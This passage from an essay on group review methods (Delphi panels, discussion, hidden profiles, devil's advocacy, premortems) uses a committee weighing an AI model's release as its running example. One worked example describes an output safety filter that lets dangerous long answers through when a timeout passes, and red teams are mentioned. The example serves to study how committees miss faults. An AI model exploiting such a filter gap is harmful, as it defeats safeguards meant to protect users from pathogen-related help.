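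The rule for deleting items can discard real faults. Delphi panels in medicine often keep a statement only if at least 75% of members agree with it. Two members of a three-person committee are only 67%, so all three would have to agree. If the three reviewers in the running example err independently and never change their minds, the committee would report 6% of the faults under that rule, compared with 78% for the pooled list. Reviewers would have to change their minds very often between rounds to close that gap.

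People may not be easy to persuade. Bolger and colleagues asked 252 people for yes-or-no forecasts, then showed each of them between 6 and 18 other answers with written reasons. Two-thirds of those answers always disagreed with the person's own. People changed at most about one answer in ten, and changes from right to wrong were about as common as changes from wrong to right. The researchers suggest that the yes-or-no format may be partly responsible, because a forecaster can't move halfway. Reviewers also face a yes-or-no question when they decide whether a passage contains a fault. On this evidence, a reviewer who alone noticed the mislogged test would probably stand by her finding against two colleagues, but she would seldom persuade them.

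### Reasons, numbers and the lone finding

Dalkey tested whether sharing reasons made a group's estimates more accurate. In one group, he had members with outlying estimates explain them and circulated the explanations. Another group saw only the median and quartiles. The reasons did not improve accuracy, but his students could offer each other only more opinion. Dalkey thought hard information might work differently, though none of his experiments fed it back. A committee member who can cite the page that shows an error has hard information to offer, so her explanation might help more.

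Bolger and colleagues' forecasts have a similar limitation. A good argument about next month's news can still lead to the wrong answer, and on one of their ten questions, changes for the worse far outnumbered changes for the better. But any colleague can check a reason like "the percentages on page 40 don't match the counts" in a minute. Reasons probably help more with faults of that kind than they did in either experiment, though neither tested this. They may help less with the release decision, where much of the argument is opinion about what the test results mean.

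Members can't check a finding they haven't seen, and a numerical summary can hide it completely. In the last row of the table, the median of the first answers is 15 and, by a common convention, the quartiles are 10 and 20. Those three figures would be the same if the fifth reviewer had answered 21 or 90. RAND's original procedure is more likely than the laboratory version to bring her finding to the other members because it asks those with outlying answers to explain them.

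Even then, the explanation goes through a facilitator. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, warn that facilitators' framing affects how members' views are reported back to the panel, and that a mixed panel seeking agreement can sideline minority insights. A facilitator who condenses "the tools crashed in these runs and the log counts them as failures" into "some concerns about test conditions" passes on the objection without the specific fault behind it. Circulating each finding in the reviewer's own words would be safer for fault-finding, though this makes the packet longer.

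### Delphi with AI

Writing those summaries and revising statements between rounds takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried giving it to AI. Nello (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, split 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. When fewer than 75% of a panel agreed with a statement, it was revised before the next round, by human reviewers for one panel and by a chain of AI programs for the other. The programs looked for references in the members' comments, summarised the supporting documents, retrieved relevant passages, and drafted a new version with citations and a log of the changes. Two researchers checked every AI draft before it went out.

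Agreement rose from 71.4% to 92.9% of the statements in the panel with human revision, and from 46.4% to 85.7% in the panel with AI revision. The AI panel gained more mostly because it started lower, with 15 statements to revise instead of 8. The net gain was 6 of the 8 failed statements with human revision and 11 of the 15 with AI revision, which is about the same proportion. Nello concludes that the AI substantially reduced manual work, but the study did not record reviewers' time or costs.

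It also did not measure whether the revised statements were more accurate. A reviser can win agreement by correcting a statement or by making it vaguer. A panel might reject "The model cannot help a novice produce a pathogen" but readily accept "The risk of misuse appears manageable with suitable safeguards", which gives a committee much less to rely on. Nello's reviewers made few changes to the AI's drafts, and in three cases they deleted a sentence beginning with "However" that they considered unnecessary. They may well have been right, but a committee looking for errors should be slow to remove reservations.

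Speed and Metwally, at Google Research, had the AI answer the questions itself. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro public evidence that predated each of six published expert consensus documents and asked it to judge the same propositions. Their results section reports full agreement with the experts on 38 of 40 propositions, or 95%, but their discussion section gives 84% of 32 propositions. They told the model to use only the older evidence, but the published conclusions may have been in its training data.

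They also had Gemini and six sleep specialists rate 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini agreed with the majority of the specialists on 19. The exception was a statement about a class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. Gemini argued mostly from the scientific literature and, unlike the specialists, never from practical experience or feasibility. In a later exercise on endurance training, it also chose "neutral" or "unsure" much less often than the human experts. An AI panellist with these habits would raise too few of the doubts that a release committee needs to hear.

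That later exercise used a single round, so its members never revised their answers in response to one another. Both studies measured success by agreement, either within a panel or between the AI and the experts. By that measure, an AI that agrees with mistaken experts scores well without catching their errors.

DeLLMphi, a Delphi in which every panellist is a language model, at least has a better measure of accuracy, because it was tested on forecasting questions with known outcomes. As Nello describes it, each model sees examples from a different superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record), and another model mediates between rounds. The panel outperformed other arrangements of language models and closed about a quarter of the gap between the general public and human superforecasters. This is evidence of accuracy on forecasts, and the same design could be tested on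 documents with seeded errors. Such a test should compare the panel with the same models working separately for the same amount of time, since models that tend to miss the same faults may gain little from exchanging answers.

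## The case for open discussion

Some versions of Delphi show members each other's answers but never let them argue, which can keep a correct answer from spreading. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave large groups a reasoning problem with a counterintuitive answer. The right answer spread when people could discuss the problem, but it spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

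### One member who can prove it

The best-known evidence for discussion comes from the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. Participants must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick the vowel and the even number. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind the odd number would break the rule, while nothing behind the even number could break it.

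Only 10% to 20% of people solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, alone. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, reports that 70% to 80% solved it when Moshman and Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998. Maciejovsky and Budescu later found a smaller improvement, from 9% to 50%. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked laypeople and specialists how well groups would do, and both guessed too low.

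*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) analyses 500 online groups of two to five people who discussed the Wason task. After talking, 64% of the groups did better than before. Of the groups that ended with a correct answer, 44% had no member who started with one, so those 44% could not have just copied a member who already knew it. Groups gained more when their members' first answers varied more, and once the researchers accounted for this variety, group size made no further difference.

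The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied how many members must be right before their group is right. One is usually enough on mathematical problems, a pattern he called "truth wins". On vocabulary and general knowledge questions, a member with the right answer usually needs support from one other member. On judgment tasks, the group usually adopts the majority's view.

In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986), Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions that make an answer demonstrable. Members must agree on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

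The mislogged cyberattack test in the running example can meet all four. The security engineer opens the log, points to the line where the tool crashed, and shows that the results table counts that run as a failure by the model. If she arrives without the log, or the chair gives her only a minute at the end, she can offer only an opinion, and two colleagues who saw nothing wrong can outvote her.

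### Arguments or confidence

A group might adopt the right answer only because the person who has it sounds sure. Trouche and colleagues tested this possibility with a different logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

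In one experiment, participants read a short argument against their own answer, with no sign of how confident its writer was. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds, while none of the 19 who had been right did. People who were more confident in the wrong answer were no harder to persuade.

Students then tried the same problem, first alone and then in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% solved it. After discussion, 14 of 22 groups did, including all 11 in which at least one member already had the right answer. In five of those 11, a single member persuaded everyone else, and in four, the most confident member had been wrong. The count excludes one group that rejected a member's right answer on the grounds that a widower, for example, might be neither married nor unmarried, an objection Trouche and colleagues thought was fair.

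They had chosen problems on which arguments were likely to matter most, and other experiments have been less encouraging. In 1997, Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right, but also in 7 of the 12 cases where it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that people who had the right answer on their own sometimes failed to mention it because they weren't sure of it. This reticence may help explain why inspection meetings lose faults that only one reviewer noticed.

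Even when a right answer can be demonstrated, the group member who has it sometimes fails to persuade the others. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a puzzle about a stamp collector, adapted from an old one in which a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, which anyone can check by adding and subtracting. But in the children's version, only 8 of the 13 groups in which someone had the right answer adopted it, compared with 14 of 15 on two other arithmetic problems. The researchers suggest that children who understood the puzzle found it hard to contradict a confident classmate whose wrong answer felt obvious.

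Across a mix of questions, discussion can therefore correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. In a 1938 experiment by Thorndike that Collins describes, people answered questions alone and then in groups. The groups were right 79% of the time when most members had been right alone, and 44% of the time when most had been wrong. Overall, the groups were right on 66% of the questions, while majority voting without discussion would have been right on 62%. For every hundred questions, discussion corrected about 17 wrong majority answers and spoiled about 13 right ones.

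Groups seem to be better at rejecting wrong ideas than at finding right ones. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, had groups of four work out a hidden rule about playing cards, such as "eights only", from examples. Groups proposed the correct rule about as often as the second-best of four people working alone, but they matched the best individual at rejecting rules that could not be right. This fits the finding that inspection meetings reduce false alarms more reliably than they find faults.

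### Faults that nobody holds whole

In the cases so far, at least one member could in principle have found the answer alone. The other argument for discussion concerns hidden profiles, where no member could. Suppose the company in the running example puts a safety filter between its model and the user. The filter checks each answer and blocks any that would help someone make a pathogen. Each of the three reviewers knows one fact about the filter that the others don't.

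| Member | What only this member knows | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist | The model's dangerous answers are all long, at least 4,000 words | The filter is there to block them |
| Security engineer | If the filter has not finished after three seconds, the user gets the answer anyway | A typical answer takes the filter less than a second |
| Statistician | The filter needs about one second for every 1,000 words | It is an ordinary figure about speed |

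The filter takes at least four seconds to process a dangerous answer, so the answer reaches the user unchecked. None of the three reviewers has reason to report a fault, so the merged list of their findings will not include this one. In the earlier calculation, pooling three independent reviewers raised the share of faults caught from 40% to 78%, but each reviewer had some chance of seeing each fault. Here each has no chance, so pooling their findings cannot catch the fault, whatever the quorum.

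A vote can go wrong in the same way. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece that points to innocence. Each sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so all three vote guilty, and giving more weight to the confident voters does not change the verdict. If they shared all their evidence, they would have three reasons to acquit and two to convict.

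The way a committee divides its work can create hidden profiles. If every member reads the whole file, everyone has all three facts about the filter, and an attentive reader might connect them. If each member reads a third, different members hold different facts. Some division is unavoidable, because a biologist knows things about pathogens that aren't in the file.

### Groups talk about what everyone knows

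Discussion only helps if members mention the relevant information they have. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attributes that students had rated as good, four neutral ones and four bad ones. Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad attributes.

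In some groups every member read all of this. In others, each member read only two of A's eight good points, a different pair for each person, but all four of his bad ones. Each member also read all four of B's good points and only one of B's bad ones. The four members together still had the complete profiles, and they were warned in the instructions that the others might have different information.

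When members had complete information, 83% of groups chose A, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among members. In the groups whose information favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, which most had already read, but no more of his bad points, which were the new information their colleagues could have supplied.

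Stasser and Titus gave two reasons: people argue for the candidate they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. The second effect occurs even when members are unbiased. If each of three members mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.4, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, while a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. Solving the filter problem requires three facts that are each known to only one member, and all three come up in only 0.4³, or about 6%, of meetings. Raising each member's probability to 0.9 would increase that to about 73%.

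The result has held up in many later experiments. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their main finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them. This is probably a ratio of odds. If so, and if groups with full information succeeded 80% of the time, groups with divided information would succeed about 33% of the time. A ratio of probabilities would give 10%.

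Repeating facts that everyone in a group already knows does little to improve its decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing what all three members already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

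Even complete sharing might not be enough, because people cling to their first choice. Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura (2021), in *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, cite an estimate by Faulmüller and colleagues that almost half of groups would still fail if members exchanged every fact. People rate information that supports their preference as more important and more credible. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Process gains in group decision making*, nonetheless attribute more of the failure to poor pooling of information. They also found that groups did better than their members did before the discussion, though well short of what the combined facts allowed.

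Critics of meetings are right that a group that fails to combine its facts has no advantage over a pooled list. But experimenters make the hidden profile hard by choosing the facts so that everyone starts out wrong. A real committee's private facts may often support the same conclusion as its shared ones, and then failing to exchange them does little harm. The laboratory failure rate therefore shows how groups handle the dangerous cases, but it is little evidence of how common those cases are.

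### Conformity, speaking order and rank

Members may also withhold a finding because of pressure from the rest of the group. Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which a participant sat with several others and said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The others were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer on most trials. People almost never made this mistake alone, but on those trials participants went along with the group in about 37% of their answers. A single ally who answered correctly greatly reduced the effect. A reviewer who can point to a page is in a stronger position than Asch's participants, who could cite only their own eyesight.

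Speaking order can keep people from sharing what they know, even when nobody feels any pressure. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt filled two urns with different mixes of two kinds of ball, each urn holding mostly one kind, and secretly picked one urn. Participants each drew a ball from it privately, then announced in turn which urn they thought it was. A single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. When the first two guesses matched, the third participant had good reason to repeat them whatever her own ball suggested, and in most such rounds later participants did follow the early guesses.

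Speaking in turn need not make a small committee's verdict less accurate. If three people are each right two-thirds of the time, their majority is right 74% of the time whether they vote secretly or speak in turn, because the third person defers only when the first two already agree. With fifteen people, a secret majority would be right about 91% of the time, while a group that speaks in turn and defers in this way would be right about 80% of the time. When the task is to list faults, deference can do harm even in a committee of three. If the first two say a page is fine, the third may drop a fault that only she has seen, and the committee will record as unanimous an opinion she did not share.

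In the stepladder technique, two members begin the discussion and the others join one at a time, each presenting their own view as they join. The group can't decide until everyone has joined. *Group-level integrative complexity* (Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, 2021) lists four papers that found benefits and one that found none. Rogelberg, who helped introduce the technique, co-wrote three of the four favourable papers. In the paper's own experiment, groups of students with opposing views summarised the discussion before each newcomer joined. Their joint statements related the different viewpoints to one another better than those of groups that talked freely, but the topic had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether they made fewer errors.

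Rank affects whether a group accepts a member's correct answer. In *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making in Permanent and Temporary Three-Man Groups* (1954), E. Paul Torrance gave several problems, including the horse trader problem, to bomber crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, in descending order of rank. Crews nearly always accepted the right answer when the pilot had it, less often when the navigator did, and least often when the gunner did. If the most junior person on a committee notices the mislogged test, the chair should probably make sure that person speaks early and shows the log.

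### Several small discussions

A large panel can combine discussion with independence by splitting into small groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 individual answers.

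Averaging can't remove a mistake that most people share. If most people think a tower is shorter than it is, averaging more of their guesses gives a more precise underestimate. When people in separate groups of five compare how they reached their figures, they may notice the mistake, and a bad argument in one group can't spread to the others. Discussion in Dalkey's groups of two or three improved about as many medians as it worsened, which suggests that talking doesn't improve estimates everywhere.

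A panel of nine reviewers could apply this by meeting as three groups of three and then merging their lists of faults. The Buenos Aires experiment scored numerical estimates, so we can't infer from it how many more faults such a panel would find. But it does weaken the assumption that discussion before pooling always makes the pooled result worse.

Task difficulty matters too. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had 1,200 people, working alone or in groups, assign imaginary students to rooms. The goal was to satisfy as many preferences as possible without breaking constraints, such as keeping two students apart. More students, rooms and constraints made the problem more complex, because moving one student could disrupt the placement of several others.

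On complex versions of the room-assignment task, the groups were as fast as the fastest individuals and more efficient than the most efficient ones. This was not true on simple versions. Even when the groups did well, the highest-scoring individuals found better solutions. A committee that can tell which of several separate attempts is best may therefore do better to collect them and choose that one. It could do this with room assignments because each one has a score. Assessing whether the filter, the monitoring and the test results together make a model safe to release involves at least as many interdependent parts, but the committee has no score for comparing attempts.

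Looking for a table whose percentages don't match its counts is closer to the simple version. One person can do it, and having two colleagues watch won't make it faster. This may partly explain why individual reading did so well in the inspection experiments, which mostly counted faults that a single reader could see.

### When a meeting adds findings

The evidence favours a meeting when a member can show the others that something is an error. The group's beliefs about its task may also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and discussed it in groups. Some believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, while others believed they did not and would have to make a judgment. When the clues were divided among the members, the groups that thought the case could be solved were more likely to find the culprit. A chair who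 asks "Which of these results can't be right, and how do we know?" is more likely to prompt a search for a provable error than one who asks whether everyone feels comfortable with the release.

A meeting is also worth holding when members have different evidence, either because they divided the file or because they have different expertise. They should then exchange facts, including facts that seemed harmless, since all three pieces of the filter problem look harmless to the people who hold them. Such facts are unlikely to come up in a free discussion. They are more likely to come up if the committee goes round the table and each member reports everything only they have read. Pooling verdicts could not bring these facts together, however carefully it was done. Written notes could bring some of them together without a meeting, provided somebody reads all the notes looking for connections.

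Members should write down their findings before they hear anyone else's. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's line experiment in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) and had some participants write their answers on paper before hearing the others. These participants went along with the group's wrong answers far less often than those who wrote nothing. A written list also lets the committee check afterwards whether any findings were dropped in the meeting, and it preserves the variety of first answers that was associated with larger gains in the 500 online groups.

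The same commitment could cause trouble if members write down how they would vote and then announce it. Nicholson and colleagues report an experiment by Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch in which 22% of groups solved a hidden profile when members began by exchanging their preferences, compared with 55% when they did not. Committees often open by asking each member whether they are inclined to approve, which encourages everyone to spend the rest of the meeting defending an opinion formed on a third of the evidence. The three reviewers would do better to start by sharing what each of them read about the filter and vote at the end.

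## The case for appointed opposition

A discussion can correct a wrong answer only if somebody questions it, and members who all favour release have little reason to. Adversarial formats give someone a reason by making opposition part of their job.

### Four procedures

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a plan the others have made. *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)* (Roberto, 2001) describes a classroom version in which half the group writes a proposal and the other half probes every part of it. The critics need no plan of their own. In the running example, the biologist and the statistician might write the case for releasing the model, and the security engineer would look for claims in it that the evidence file doesn't support.

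In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup recommends a plan and states its assumptions, another builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two debate. If the first subgroup assumes that the model's safety filter will block dangerous answers, the second assumes that it won't and works out what the company should do in that case, such as releasing the model only to customers it has vetted.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, in which a group assumes that its plan has already failed. As Collins describes it in *The premortem*, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each member writes down, alone, every reason they can think of. The members then take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Apart from the imagined failure, this is close to the opening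 of the nominal group technique.

A red team is a separate group that tries to break the plan or the product. It might find the faulty filter from the hidden profile example more easily than the three reviewers could. If the team got the model to write a dangerous answer, the answer would reach them, because the filter takes too long to check answers of that length. Failed attacks are harder to interpret, since a more skilled attacker might have succeeded. The experiments below tested the other three procedures but not red teams.

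### Why the job might matter

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, argues that projects fail partly because people who have doubts about a plan are reluctant to voice them at the planning stage. McDermott (2023), writing for the US research organisation MITRE, blames this reluctance on social pressure, lack of time and the wish to keep things harmonious. In her view, a premortem works because it taps "people's desire to be insightful and show off their cleverness". Finding problems is the task in a premortem, so someone who raises a tenth one is doing it well rather than holding everyone up, as she would be in an ordinary meeting.

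One of Klein's examples, which Collins retells, concerns software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent team member said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

In that story the group already knew the fault and the remedy, and the premortem only got people to speak. Separate written lists could have done the same. The case for appointed opposition over pooled review is stronger if being assigned to find faults also makes people search harder and find things they would otherwise have missed.

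### Graded business plans

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with consensus groups, whose members discussed freely and looked for a solution everyone could accept. The groups worked on a business case, and judges graded their recommendations and the assumptions they identified. Both adversarial formats produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

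A business case has no answer key, so "quality" here means the judges' opinion of a written plan. Judges may give higher ratings to plans that anticipate objections, and the adversarial formats teach people to write such plans. Anticipating objections would improve the plan, but the ratings can't show how many errors the group missed.

The result did carry over to more experienced people. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that middle managers also made better decisions with either adversarial format than by consensus, though they accepted the decisions less readily. The two adversarial formats did equally well. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that adversarial groups made better recommendations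 than their best individual member, while consensus groups did not significantly improve even on their average member. This is more than the inspection meetings achieved, but these groups were compared with one person's plan, not with a list pooled from every member.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better performance than unchallenged expert advice. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Unchallenged advice is a weaker baseline than a good discussion. The experiments also measured performance differently, and in some, people predicted a number and were scored on how close they came.

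Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from five decades. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies of practising managers supported dialectical inquiry. Individual experiments disagree about what each method does better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, though those groups took longer to produce their plans. A committee probably shouldn't choose between the two on this evidence, but devil's advocacy is easier to arrange because nobody has to write a second plan.

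Some comparisons with consensus found no benefit. *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies and Their Effects* reports no significant differences in decision quality, but it had only 12 groups, four for each format, so it could have missed even a large effect. In Fjermestad's (2005) study of online groups, *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, dialectical inquiry made people feel that they had evaluated the problem more deeply, but their decisions were no more effective. After a hard debate, committee members may likewise be wrongly convinced that it was thorough.

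Even where the adversarial groups did better, the opposition may not have been the cause. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that these techniques also structure the group's work. Members divide into subgroups, write down their assumptions and go over the plan a second time, and any of these steps might help without an opponent.

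### What premortem experiments measured

Collins points out that Klein's article overstates the result of the one experiment it cites. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein describes this as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons correctly, but the researchers never assessed whether the reasons were good, so the extra ones could have been real faults, false alarms or a mixture.

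Other experiments measured confidence. In one that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. After the students proposed solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem condition. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop when students evaluated a university's response to a security breach. Doing the premortem in a group lowered confidence no more than doing it alone.

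Losing confidence makes a group more accurate if it was overconfident, but less accurate if its plan was sound. Neither experiment could show which had happened, because nobody carried out the plans.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made people less confident, but had the side effect of making them blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who had done a premortem were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so the effect may be weaker when a committee reviews other people's work. Where members helped to build or test the model, though, they will find it easier to blame an imagined failure on theft by a foreign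 government than on their own misreading of a log.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) ran the experiment closest to a committee's work, with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Collins describes how they trained teams of four to six in either brainstorming or the premortem, then gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics who didn't know which technique a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 on both. They were also better at finding risks that people on the real project behind the scenario had failed to foresee.

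That last measure resembles a set of seeded errors, since the researchers knew from history what had gone wrong. The main score is less suited to reviewing an evidence file, because it doesn't fall when a team adds implausible risks to its list, and its creativity requirement would exclude an error such as a table whose percentages don't match its counts. If the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, each member also wrote down ideas alone before sharing them, which may account for some of the teams' advantage over brainstorming.

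### Assigned and sincere objections

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is the main critic of assigned dissent. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), she and her colleagues compared the effects of a sincere dissenter, a devil's advocate, and no dissent. According to the abstract, as reproduced in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, people exposed to a sincere dissenter had a larger share of original thoughts, considered the opposite position more, and changed their attitudes more. The devil's advocate led people to think of more support for their initial opinion. On that evidence, a committee that already favors releasing a model could appoint an opponent and end up with more reasons to release it.

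Participants in that experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore tested three versions in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. In one, the group knew the advocate agreed with the position she had to argue. In another, they knew she disagreed with it, and in the third, they didn't know her view. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. A sincere minority led to better results than all three kinds of advocate.

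An appointed opponent did less good than someone who objected without being asked, even when she believed what she was saying and the group knew it. Sincerity therefore isn't enough, because the assignment itself seems to weaken her effect.

In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, whereas a colleague who truly believes something different shocks them into rethinking the issue. A less psychological reason to discount an assigned objection is that an advocate would have objected whatever she saw, while a colleague who objects unprompted has presumably seen something wrong, so the fact that she objects is evidence.

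If that is why sincere dissent works better, the difference should shrink when the objector can prove her point. A log line showing that a tool crashed is just as good evidence when a devil's advocate points to it. Sincerity would matter more in the release decision, where members must judge how seriously to take a doubt that nobody can settle. Nemeth and her colleagues measured thoughts, attitudes and solutions, so their results can't confirm this for errors in a file.

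Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested real and assigned dissent on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed beforehand on the best option and others were split, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group sought information supporting the option it already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy, partly because it made members less confident. Devil's advocacy reduced the bias somewhat, according to Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001). This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a role-player only hardens opinions, although searching for information and thinking up arguments are different activities.

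### When nobody starts out right

One advantage of sincere dissenters, apart from their sincerity, is that they may be right. The more varied a group's first opinions, the more likely it is that one of them is correct. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed their 2006 experiment to separate the benefit of disagreement from the benefit of having a member with the right answer.

Students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four pilots. The full file listed ten attributes of each pilot. The best pilot had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. The task was a hidden profile, so members received partial sheets on which the best pilot looked worst, with three good and three bad attributes, while the others each had four good and two bad. In a trial run, 87% of people who saw the full file picked the best pilot, compared with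 11% of those who saw a partial sheet.

Members studied their sheets for 25 minutes, privately recorded a preference and handed everything in. The experimenters used these preferences to form groups of three, and told each group that every member knew some things the others didn't and that one pilot was clearly the best. The groups had to decide unanimously. The experimenters excluded 14 of the 149 groups because of faulty video recordings, which left 135.

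| Members before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong pilot | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Had all the facts from the start | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member's first choice was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. They spent less of their time repeating facts that everyone knew or that supported their own first choice, and they brought up more about the right pilot. One group that agreed mentioned no facts and stopped once its members found that they preferred the same pilot.

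About 43% of three-member groups chose correctly, whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different pilots. One dissenter may therefore be enough for a committee of three.

The step from 7% to 26% is the most interesting result and also the least secure. If one more of the groups that agreed had chosen the best pilot, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The step from 26% to 62% is much firmer. In an earlier study, Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement in some groups and found no benefit. Of those groups, 12% chose correctly, compared with 24% of the others. However, they tried to create it by handing out different facts, and at most 15 of 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of opinions.

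People were also assigned to the 135 groups only partly at random. Unanimous trios are rare when opinions are spread over three wrong pilots (on the trial-run figures, about 8% of random trios would all prefer the same one), so the experimenters formed them whenever they could. They also could not control who preferred the best pilot. People who picked him from a misleading sheet may have been more careful readers or more persuasive colleagues than the rest, and if so, those traits account for some of the 62%. This problem has less effect on the rise from 7% to 26%, since everyone in those groups had started out wrong.

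### Choosing dissenters or assigning a role

A committee that can choose its members should probably include people who disagree about the case in front of it. Choosing people from different professions doesn't guarantee this, since a security engineer, a biologist and a statistician may all arrive in favour of release. Recruiting someone who opposes every release doesn't help much either, because colleagues can predict her objection without reading the file.

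Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that many groups can't choose members this way. A standing committee keeps the same members from one decision to the next, and nobody knows their opinions on a file until they have read it. If they then all agree, any opposition has to be assigned. The 2006 experiment had no devil's advocates, so it can't show how many of the 26 groups that started in agreement and failed would have done better with one.

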